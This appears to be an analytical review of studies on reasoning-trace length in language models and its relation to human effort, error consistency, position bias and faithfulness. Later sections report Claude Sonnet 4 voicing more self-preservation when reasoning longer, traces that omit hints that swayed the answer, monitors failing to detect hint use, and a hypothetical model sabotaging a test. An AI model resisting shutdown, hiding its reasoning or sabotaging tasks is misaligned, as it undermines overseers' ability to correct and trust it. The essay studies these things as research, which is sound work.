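Here C is trace length and RT is reaction time. The correlation can change only if the setting lengthens some traces proportionally more than others. A model that padded every trace by the same proportion would therefore do as well on this test as one that used the extra length productively.

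Hu and Wang also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as under the alternative they tested. This is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds.

They conclude that the effort setting caps length and that training determines how the model divides its effort between questions. That would explain the results, but so would a setting that has little effect on easy problems. The idea of a cap also doesn't fit well with the account by Sun and colleagues, in which gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords, which don't themselves limit length.

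Hu and Wang also tested whether sums that are harder for people get longer traces, comparing addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the version that is harder for people got longer traces. The 48 consist of the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, which hardly changed the traces, so they provide less independent evidence than 48 separate comparisons would. But the direction is consistent, and carrying significantly slowed people down and lengthened gpt-oss-120b's traces when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. These results make it unlikely that the model's traces are equally long whatever the sum, though the effects of digit count and carrying are small.

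### A task without formal cues

A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using a task in which a problem's form reveals little about its difficulty. Each of 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two explanations are that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the better one, and that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Each of 120 people answered 40 items.

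Longer items take longer to read, which complicates any comparison between humans and models. Item length correlated with human reaction time at 0.67, so a model that wrote more about longer items would appear to match people even if it responded to nothing else. Arthur therefore removed the effect of prompt length from both measures. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33.

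DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. This was the lowest of the eight models, but the difference from DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary language modelling, in which a less obvious answer takes more words to justify.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Together with the correlations, this supports the claim that the same questions are hard for both, on a task where a model can't easily detect difficulty from a question's form.

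Arthur's main results use one run per item at a temperature of 0. When Arthur averaged gpt-oss-20b's token counts over 25 runs per item at a temperature of 1, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The rise for DeepSeek-R1 was smaller and not significant.

The length of a single trace is a noisy measure of a question's typical length, just as a mean from few attempts is noisy. If R is the reliability of a single run, noise multiplies the correlation by √R. An increase from 0.41 to 0.55 would correspond to a reliability of (0.41 / 0.55)², or 0.56, so 44% of the variance in a single run's length would come from differences between attempts at the same question. But Arthur changed the temperature as well as the number of runs, and temperature also affects the correlation. At a temperature of 2, averaging 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b gave a correlation of only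 0.22.

### Correlations that rise with aggregation

A study of content moderation gives the clearest demonstration of what averaging does. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed pairs of invented social media posts to 1,854 people and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs. Six reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, then judged the same pairs.

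Davidson varied the difficulty of the choice by changing what the two posts contained. If one post contains a racist slur and the other contains none, the choice is easy. If both contain the same slur, the judge has to weigh the topic, the replies or who is speaking. People took about 31% longer when the two posts had the same slur, and the models' traces were between 51% and 306% longer. A computer combined the posts' features at random and all the posts share one format, so it is hard to attribute these increases to longer or more complicated text. Because Davidson controlled the difficulty, the results show that similar offensiveness made both people and models slower to decide, which is a stronger claim than a correlation between two measures of effort.

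The correlation between the two measures depends enormously on how coarsely the pairs are grouped. The last column is Davidson's estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach, given the noise in the human averages:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Correlation across the six models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single pairs) | 27,071 | 0.15 to 0.19 | not estimated |
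| Slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

The models' responses are the same in every row. To see how this happens, suppose that the combination of slurs accounts for 5% of the variance in human times and 60% of the variance in trace length, and that these two parts correlate at 0.9. Suppose also that everything else that affects the human times is unrelated to everything else that affects the traces. The correlation over single pairs is then

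0.9 × √(0.05 × 0.60) = 0.16

With 28 groups, each average covers about 967 pairs, so nearly all the unrelated variation cancels out. The correlation between the averages is 0.89. These shares are invented, but they give results close to Davidson's.

Averaging alone doesn't produce the increase. Davidson also put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, and the correlations stayed between about 0.14 and 0.19. Random groups have no slurs or topics in common, so averaging removes both the noise and the variation that humans and models share.

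A low correlation for single decisions is therefore not evidence that people and models respond differently. One person's time on one pair depends on reading speed, attention and much else, and even a predictor that captured the main effects of all the features Davidson varied would correlate with it at only about 0.26. The correlation of 0.93 is between averages for kinds of decision, so it doesn't show that trace length can predict how long a particular person will take over a particular pair, just as Robinson's correlations between states didn't describe individuals.

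The kind of decision may be enough to choose which cases a person should review, but the amount of reasoning on a single case also provides some information. The models agreed with the human judge on 75% to 95% of the pairs on which they reasoned least, and on 51% to 63% of those on which they reasoned most. Chance agreement is 50%.

The pairs in this task have no correct answer, and only one person judged each pair. The study therefore can't show whether longer attempts at the same decision turn out better or worse.

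### Successful people and failing models

Han-yu Wang (not the co-author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*) addresses this question using data released by de Varda and colleagues. Wang distinguishes difficulty registration (how closely effort follows a question's difficulty) from deliberation allocation (how an agent distributes further work once it has met difficulty). For example, two agents could both spend longer on hard puzzles, but one might give up early on attempts that are going badly while the other keeps going until it fails.

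The main test uses H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer traces from five reasoning models, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of −0.05. The reasoning models' trace lengths therefore somewhat follow the human order of difficulty, but the match is much weaker than the 0.97 correlation suggests.

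Wrong attempts were far longer than right ones for the models. In the four models with the most data, the gap was between 1.5 and 3.1 standard deviations of log trace length. For people, wrong attempts were shorter by a tenth of a standard deviation, which looks like no relation at all. Wang's Mundlak regressions of log time or log trace length on correctness separate the two sources of this gap:

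| Group | Slope within puzzles | Slope between puzzles | Coefficient on the puzzle mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.24 | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| Models | −0.23 | −1.21 | −0.98 |

The last column is the between slope minus the within slope, and it shows only that the two clearly differ in both groups. Both people and models spend longer on puzzles that few of them solve. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, but models' successful attempts were shorter, so the within slopes have opposite signs. For people, the two slopes nearly cancel when all the attempts are pooled, which is why success and failure seemed to take the same time.

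### What the joint regression compares

Wang's headline figure comes from a single regression on people and models together, in which the models' slope is 0.66 log units below the human one. Wang also ran the regressions on two other tasks from the PNAS data: INTUIT, which tests intuitive reasoning about short scenes, and Cortes, which tests relational reasoning. Subtracting the human slope from the model slope in the separate regressions gives another estimate of the same difference:

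| Task | People alone | Models alone | Difference | Joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.97 |

(The models' slope on H-ARC is −0.27 here and −0.23 in the Mundlak table because Wang's Mundlak regression is not exactly equivalent to fixed effects.)

On INTUIT, the two estimates of the difference agree. The model slope and the difference are both negative, but the result is weaker than on H-ARC because the human slope is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.087). On Cortes, the two estimates differ widely. When Wang analysed each group separately, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, with a model slope of +0.31. In the joint regression, the model slope was −0.50.

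The change happens because the joint regression gives each problem a single intercept that people and models share. On Cortes, people supply over 97% of the observations, so the intercepts almost entirely reflect how long people took. If a hard problem lengthens model traces more than it lengthens human times, the shared intercept removes only part of the effect of difficulty on the models, and the rest is included in the models' slope.

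An invented example shows how this can reverse the sign. Suppose people take equally long over two problems, and four models try each one. On the easy problem, three models are right with a log length of 6.2 and one is wrong with 6.0. On the hard problem, one is right with 7.2 and three are wrong with 7.0. Right attempts are longer by 0.2 on both problems, and a regression on the models alone would give that result. In the joint regression, the shared intercepts are equal because people took the same time over both problems. The models' slope is then the difference between the average for all their right attempts, 6.45, and the average for all their wrong ones, 6.75, which is −0.30.

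Wang attributes the change on Cortes to the shared intercepts but still counts the task as showing a difference between people and models. The separate regressions seem more reliable, because each removes the effect of problem difficulty for its own group, and they give a difference of only −0.11. Even that is uncertain, since each model made between five and eight errors on 58 problems, and the human regression includes 28 problems that the models' regression does not. Cortes is therefore poor evidence that people and models allocate effort differently. On H-ARC, the models' traces also lengthen more steeply with difficulty than human times do, so the −0.51 is probably closer to a within-puzzle difference than the −0.66, and the human and model effects still have opposite signs.

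### One run per puzzle

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the models' within-puzzle slope compares different models. If QwQ-32B writes a long trace and fails where DeepSeek-R1 writes a short one and succeeds, the puzzle may have been harder for QwQ.

Wang also repeated the joint regression with one model at a time. All 18 combinations of model and task gave a negative difference, and QwQ had the most negative one on every task. But each regression includes only one attempt per puzzle by the model, so it can't compare that model's attempts at the same puzzle. It compares the model's traces across different puzzles, after subtracting an intercept that comes mostly from human data. If difficulty affects QwQ's trace length more than it affects human times, the slope will be negative whether or not QwQ's long attempts at a given puzzle do worse.

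The human slope has a similar weakness. The released data don't identify who made each attempt, so the regression can't include a separate intercept for each person. A few people who rushed through every puzzle and failed most of them would produce a positive slope, even if no one did better on their slow attempts than on their fast ones. The +0.24 may partly reflect a difference between careful and careless participants.

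Other studies ran one model repeatedly on the same question but included no human attempts at those questions. In mathematics, their results mostly agree with Wang's result for models. Hassid and colleagues, for example, found that the longest of 20 attempts was much less accurate than a random one. A proper test of allocation would need several runs per model and several identifiable people on the same puzzles, and so far none of these studies has both.

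### Giving up and carrying on

H-ARC recorded every change people made to their answer grids, which gives some idea of how they spent their time. Among wrong attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter a median of 79. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked for a long time and still failed. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the human slope fell from +0.24 to about +0.13.

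Part of this could arise because a right answer requires a complete grid, while a person can submit a wrong one at any point. Right answers therefore take more clicks even if they take no more thought. The adjustment removes much of the effect of these extra clicks, along with any thinking that people did while clicking. The slope was also larger on the hardest quarter of puzzles (+0.32) than on the easiest quarter (+0.13). We would expect this if people give up more often on hard puzzles, but hard puzzles may also need more edits.

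The models' wrong traces differed from correct ones in content as well as length. Wang compared traces after adjusting for length, puzzle and model. On H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.43 more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On Cortes, the share of repeated five-word sequences was about 7 percentage points higher in wrong traces. Neither difference was reliable on the other task, so there doesn't seem to be one style of wrong trace. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also wrote more on Cortes when it was wrong.

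To explain the contrast between people and models, Wang uses an idea from the study of rational decisions under limited time, which is that an agent should continue only while another step is worth its cost. If V(s_t) is the value of stopping now with the best answer so far, and κ is the cost of one more step, the net value of that step is

E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ

A person who sees no way forward expects little improvement and stops, so their failed attempts are short. A model's estimate of further improvement may stay high, or its training may have penalized further steps only slightly or even rewarded long traces for their own sake. Any of these would make failed attempts long. The data can't distinguish between them because trace length depends on both unknown parts of the formula.

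The signs of the slopes also don't show whether people or models use their time better. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of decision-making, an agent that stops at the best moment still makes less accurate decisions when it takes longer, so long failures are compatible with a sensible policy. Short failures can be sensible too, if the person was right that more time wouldn't have helped. Wang proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to find out what the extra tokens achieve. The equivalent for people would be to give some of them more time or a larger reward for solving the puzzle, and see whether those who would have given up then succeed.

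## Does longer reasoning make models less coherent or more biased?

Trace length may also be related to the kind of mistake a model makes. A model can give the same wrong answer every time or a different answer each time. The distinction matters for AI safety because a powerful system that steadily pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both kinds of error and concluded that the longer models reason, the less consistent their failures become.

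### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues usually sampled each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

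error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time, and at 1, none of its error is consistent. The main results use a version based on probabilities (Kullback–Leibler divergence), but squared error gave similar results and is easier to work out by hand. Take a question with four options, where A is right, and let p_c be the share of attempts that choose option c. Scoring the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0 gives an error of 2(1 − p_A) and a variance of 1 − Σp_c²:

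| Share choosing A, B, C, D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two rows have the same accuracy, but the wrong answers in the second are more scattered. The last row has the highest accuracy and the highest error-incoherence. When a model gives only two distinct answers to a question and one of them is right, error-incoherence on that question equals accuracy, so a high value can simply mean that the model rarely fails.

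Something similar happens on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks that Hägele and colleagues scored by which unit tests the model's code passed. Error-incoherence here is the average pass rate, weighted toward tests that fail more often. A high value means most of the model's failures are on tests it passes in other attempts.

### Three comparisons with length

Hägele and colleagues related error-incoherence to length in three ways, and the results don't all point in the same direction:

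| Comparison | Kind of evidence | Error-incoherence with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sorted by average trace length | Between questions | Rises |
| Attempts above and below each question's median length | Within questions | Rises |
| Larger reasoning budgets | Intervention | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |

The comparison between questions is the broadest. It includes GPQA, SWE-Bench (where the number of actions replaces trace length) and questions about AI safety, with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family among the models. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by trace length also sorts them by difficulty, and accuracy was lower on the questions with longer traces. Lower accuracy doesn't automatically raise error-incoherence, since a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way scores zero, so the errors on long-trace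 questions really were less consistent. But a hard question may have several plausible wrong answers, and a model's answers would then vary regardless of how much it wrote.

Splitting each question's attempts at their median length removes that problem. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-Bench, while average accuracy was about the same in both halves.

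On GPQA, however, each attempt at a question had a different random set of worked examples in its prompt. If some sets made a model both write more and answer less predictably, their effect would be mistaken for an effect of length. SWE-Bench attempts had no random examples and show the same pattern, so the examples probably don't explain all of it. Giving every attempt at a GPQA question the same examples would show whether the pattern holds without this variation.

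Causes that vary between attempts are harder to rule out. Suppose a model strongly favors one answer from the start in half of its attempts at each of two questions, and gives that answer after 2,000 tokens. In these attempts it always favors the right answer to the first question and the same wrong answer to the second. In the other attempts it favors no answer at first, reasons for 6,000 tokens and then guesses between the right answer and one wrong one. Both the short and the long attempts are right 50% of the time, but error-incoherence is 0% among the short attempts and 50% among the long ones. The real data show the same pattern, but in this example the extra reasoning has no effect, because cutting the long attempts short would only make the model guess sooner.

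The questions themselves could also contribute. Often only one or two options have a short argument in their favour, while any option can be defended with a long enough argument. Long attempts would then end in a wider range of answers even if the model reasoned equally well at every length.

The budget experiment changes how much the model may reason, so it is the best test of whether reasoning itself makes errors less consistent. On GPQA, larger budgets improved performance and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues say the much larger effect of natural variation overshadows this one. But the larger effect is not better evidence about what reasoning does, because first impressions and other attempt-level causes can produce it. These results give a developer who wants more consistent errors no reason to lower the budget. Hägele and colleagues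 suggest that larger budgets leave more room for backtracking and correcting mistakes, but the details of how the commercial budgets work are not public.

*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a different intervention. Extending traces with prompts such as "Wait" raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The paper explains the decline with a simple probabilistic model in which more thinking increases the variance of the output. The prompts may also hint to the model that its answer was wrong, which a larger reasoning budget doesn't do. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it can fall even when variance rises.

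Averaging several attempts lowers error-incoherence much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. For example, if bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging ten attempts cuts variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%. This works for questions, but an agent can't repeat most real-world actions and average the results.

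### What the results imply about AI failures

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents and argue that this pattern makes research on badly specified training goals relatively more important.

RobertM sharply criticized this conclusion in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that the measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent, even though it would nearly always do what it was aiming to do, and a broken model that always gives the same output would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent.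 In the Gemma 3 results, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. But RobertM does not object to the results on length, and writes that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence increases with task length.

The paper's team accepted some of this in a reply. They proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from two properties they had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the later version uses "error-incoherence", but the later version still ends with the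 prediction about how advanced systems will fail.

RobertM's objection about the definition seems right to me in substance, and a multiple-choice example makes it concrete.

Suppose a model's goal is to fail a test, and it picks one of the three wrong options at random each time. It always pursues that goal, but its error-incoherence is 33% because its answers vary. An agent that sabotaged the same project in ten different ways would look inconsistent for the same reason.

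The choice of tasks limits the conclusion too. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what developers intended the models to do and what they trained them to do. They expect such a mismatch, where it exists, to come to cause most of the error as models improve. Their data therefore support the narrower claim that current models' errors vary more between attempts on the questions where they reason longest, and among the attempts where they reason longest. Running a task again will often expose errors of that kind. The data provide little evidence about how a model with a harmful goal would behave.

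### Position bias

A model can also be consistently wrong for a trivial reason, such as position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that this bias grows with trace length. In 12 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark, questions with longer traces had higher position bias scores after adjustment for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.11 to 0.41. The models were two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two base models prompted to reason step by step, and the full DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA.

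The abstract describes this relationship as holding "within any reasoning-capable model", but the score is calculated per question, so the comparison is between questions. Adjusting for accuracy is an attempt to remove difficulty, and it can't do the work of question fixed effects. (Fixed effects aren't available here at all, because with one score per question they would absorb the whole outcome.) Accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the adjustment leaves in whatever it misses. If L is length, B is position bias and A is accuracy, the partial correlation is

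r_LB·A = (r_LB − r_LA r_BA) / √((1 − r_LA²)(1 − r_BA²))

If difficulty correlates at 0.7 with both length and bias and at −0.8 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the three, then length and bias correlate at 0.49 and each correlates with accuracy at −0.56. The partial correlation between length and bias, controlling for accuracy, is then 0.26, which is well inside the reported range even though length has no effect on bias in this example. Accuracy is also partly a result of position bias, since a model that favours option A gets more questions wrong when another option is correct. Controlling for accuracy can therefore distort the relationship between length and bias as well as reduce confounding.

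A within-question version would be easy to run. The experimenter would shuffle the options on every attempt, split each question's attempts at their median length, and measure how much an option's position affects the model's choice in each half.

*More Thinking, More Bias* also includes an intervention that cuts a trace at some point and lets the model continue from there. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of continuations that shifted towards an option in a favoured position rose from 16% for early cuts to 32% for late ones. Unlike in the correlations, the experimenter chooses the cutting point. But the cuts are grouped by absolute position, so late cuts can come only from long traces. Suppose that two thirds of traces are short and shift 8% of the time, while the rest are long and shift 32% of the time wherever the cut falls. Early cuts then average 16% and late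 cuts 32%, even though moving the cut makes no difference to any trace. Comparing early and late cuts in the same long traces would avoid this problem.

The full DeepSeek-R1 had very little position bias overall (0.019) and somewhat more in the quarter of questions with the longest traces (0.071). The paper interprets this as a bias that still builds up with length but is hidden by high accuracy. If the questions with the longest traces are also the hardest for the model, difficulty would explain the figures equally well.

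Position bias in answers given without reasoning did not correlate with length, which may help test whether question difficulty explains the bias. If difficult questions caused more position bias on their own, direct answers to the questions with long reasoning traces should also be more biased. This test works only if "length" means the length of the trace a model writes when it reasons about the same question. Direct answers are all short, so a lack of correlation with their own length would be weak evidence.

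### Other biases under assigned reasoning

Comparisons between models can suggest the opposite. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models several documents and varied where the relevant one appeared. Reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than other models, and the paper infers that spending more tokens on reasoning reduces position bias. But the two kinds of model also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

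*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead asked the same four small models to reason by explaining themselves before choosing. The estimated position bias moved further from zero in all four. It went from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen's preference switched to the other position. This intervention provides evidence that some reasoning can strengthen position bias compared with none, but it doesn't show that a long trace is worse than a short one.

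Two experiments that varied how much models reasoned found little increase or decrease in bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested for cognitive biases with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, ten samples per condition, and a matched model without reasoning in each of four families. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more, and no reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), raising the effort setting made traces much longer in all but one of the adjustable models, but their answers followed cues in the prompt about as often as before. These results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning removes bias, and equally against a general claim that it adds bias.

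### When a biased model stops early

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, provide a case in which the correlation with length could easily mislead. They asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of estimates that do,

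bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which corresponds to 90% of estimates on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

In most of the models, longer traces had lower bias. Betley and colleagues warn against reading this as a benefit of reasoning, because models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Suppose half of a model's first estimates fall on the good side, and the model stops reasoning in those cases. It revises the other half until 60% of them have crossed the threshold to the good side. The short attempts then have a bias of 1.0 and the long ones a bias of 0.2, so longer reasoning appears to reduce bias. But the first estimates had no overall bias, and the revisions produced the entire final bias of 0.6.

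Some real traces resemble this. Claude Opus 4.7's successive estimates moved up when a high number would help the good cause and down when a low one would. The evidence on length mixes within-question and between-question comparisons because the groups pool attempts at nine estimation questions.

Betley and colleagues also report that Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning levels. This result comes from changing the reasoning setting, so the stopping rule can't explain it in the same way. More reasoning may therefore reduce Claude's bias on balance, even though individual traces drift towards the favoured answer. The setting may also change how the model approaches the estimate from the start.

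### Self-preservation

Gema and colleagues asked models human-written questions about traits such as willingness to be shut down, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. They describe the effect as specific to that model, and other models showed different patterns.

According to the study's summary, the increase occurs both "in longer reasoning traces" and "when given more time to reason", which are separate claims. The first matches the study's natural lengths and is within-question evidence, so the question could have unsettled the model in some attempts, both lengthening the reasoning and changing the answer. The second matches the assigned budgets and is evidence from an intervention, although the wording of the budget prompts might contribute to the increase.

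Less consistent answers could be mistaken for a stronger preference for self-preservation. Hägele and colleagues found that answers to questions from the same collection varied more where models reasoned longer, and that Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. Suppose a model chooses the self-preserving option 5% of the time after short reasoning, and longer reasoning makes a tenth of its answers random choices between two options. The share rises to 9.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%), nearly doubling without any new preference. Random answers can't push the share above 50%, and they should lower a share that starts above 50%. Testing whether high shares fall would help separate noise from a real change in the model's preferences.

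### Monitorability, training length and difficulty

Length also matters to people who read traces to catch misbehaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured how well a second model, the monitor, could tell from a trace whether an addition to the prompt, usually a hint, had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56.

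They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, and changed either the longest response allowed during training or the difficulty of the problems. These are the average scores over four subject areas:

| What changed in training | Setting | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response allowed | 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| | 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| | 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
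| Difficulty of problems | Easy | 0.39 |
| | Medium | 0.36 |
| | Hard | 0.21 |

Both comparisons changed how the model was trained. They show that a model allowed longer responses during training wrote traces that were harder to monitor, even though it performed slightly better. They don't show that a longer trace from a given model is harder to monitor than a shorter one. Monitorability fell most on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, and hardly at all on general questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer training responses encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning. They also point out that the model rarely solved the hard problems, so it had little success to learn from.

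Monitorability also depended on question difficulty, which is a between-question result. It fell as logic puzzles of the same type got larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on the easier science questions in MMLU. The puzzles are the better evidence, because GPQA and MMLU differ in more than difficulty. Xiong and colleagues think that on questions beyond its ability, a model may use a hint without writing out how. Since harder questions also tend to produce longer traces, a study that pooled questions could find that long traces are less monitorable even if a longer trace gave the monitor more information on any one question.

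## Do the same confounds affect explanations and measures of faithfulness?

A reasoning trace or explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they measure something related to it, such as whether the answer changes when they remove the trace. Most of these measures also depend on how hard the question is for the model, or on whether the model answers correctly. A correlation between measured faithfulness and trace length can therefore arise in the same way as the one between length and error.

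### Unfaithfulness as disguised accuracy

Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed an early measure of faithfulness in 2023. They compared a model's answers with and without a reasoning trace and counted how often they matched. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the trace and may have written it to justify an answer it would have given anyway. Under this measure, traces count as unfaithful when a high share of answers stay the same.

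Accuracy affects this score directly. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, is right with probability a both with and without a trace, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If the two answers are otherwise unrelated, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² / 3

This is 25% for a model that guesses and 81% for one that is right 90% of the time, even though the trace has the same role in both.

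Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of open models. Some weak models got high unfaithfulness scores because they preferred one letter regardless of the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without a reasoning trace, and divided the original score by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score and 74% of the variance in the corrected one.

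Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is a doubtful guide to faithfulness. That seems right, but their correction probably adds to the problem. A model that always picks A keeps the same letter whenever the options are reordered, so its score is 1 / 1 = 1. A model that answers every question correctly without reasoning keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time, because the right option moves, so its score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. Neither model uses its trace, yet the accurate one is scored as four times as unfaithful. This division may account for some of the 74%.

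### Labels from human readers

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts read more than 1,000 traces by four models and label each as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for signs that the model had justified a predetermined answer, or that its steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer. On a set of logic questions, they judged 18% of traces unfaithful on the easy ones and 38% on the hard ones.

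The labels also correlate with whether the answer is correct. In the released data, which Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 45% of traces with wrong answers are labelled unfaithful, against 14% of those with right answers. Answer correctness alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.696. None of the purpose-built metrics beat that, and the number of steps in the trace scored only 0.575. A language model prompted to act as a judge did better, at 0.782.

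When Angdembay and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers separately, three of the metrics still had some success on the right answers (0.63 to 0.67). On the wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful traces are, no metric was detectably better than chance. The judge also did worse on the wrong answers (0.679) than on the right ones (0.830). A metric's overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can pick out the unfaithful traces among a model's errors.

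One of the metrics removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes. A larger change is supposed to indicate a more faithful trace, because the answer depends more on the steps. But the traces that the experts considered faithful, with right answers, had the lowest average score (0.230), while right answers with an after-the-fact justification averaged 0.405. A model that can easily solve a question can presumably fill in a missing step, so removing one has little effect on the answer even when the trace is faithful.

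The experts' labels may also be biased, because the experts could probably tell which answers were wrong and may have judged those traces more harshly. Analyzing right and wrong answers separately doesn't hold the question constant, because the right answers come disproportionately from easier questions. The benchmark has almost four traces per question, but they come from different models, so comparing traces within a question would partly compare the models.

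Uncertainty raises the same issue. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored how unfaithful the final answer is to the steps before it. This score correlated with the model's uncertainty about the answer (0.33 to 0.80, depending on the model and dataset), while a score for the whole trace showed no clear relation. Models tend to be less certain on hard questions, so that correlation could come from differences between questions. Testing this would require several attempts per question.

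### Hints that a trace does not mention

Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that traces that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, averaging 2,064 tokens against 1,439 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6,003 against 4,737 for DeepSeek-R1. Faithfulness was also lower on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, by a relative 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

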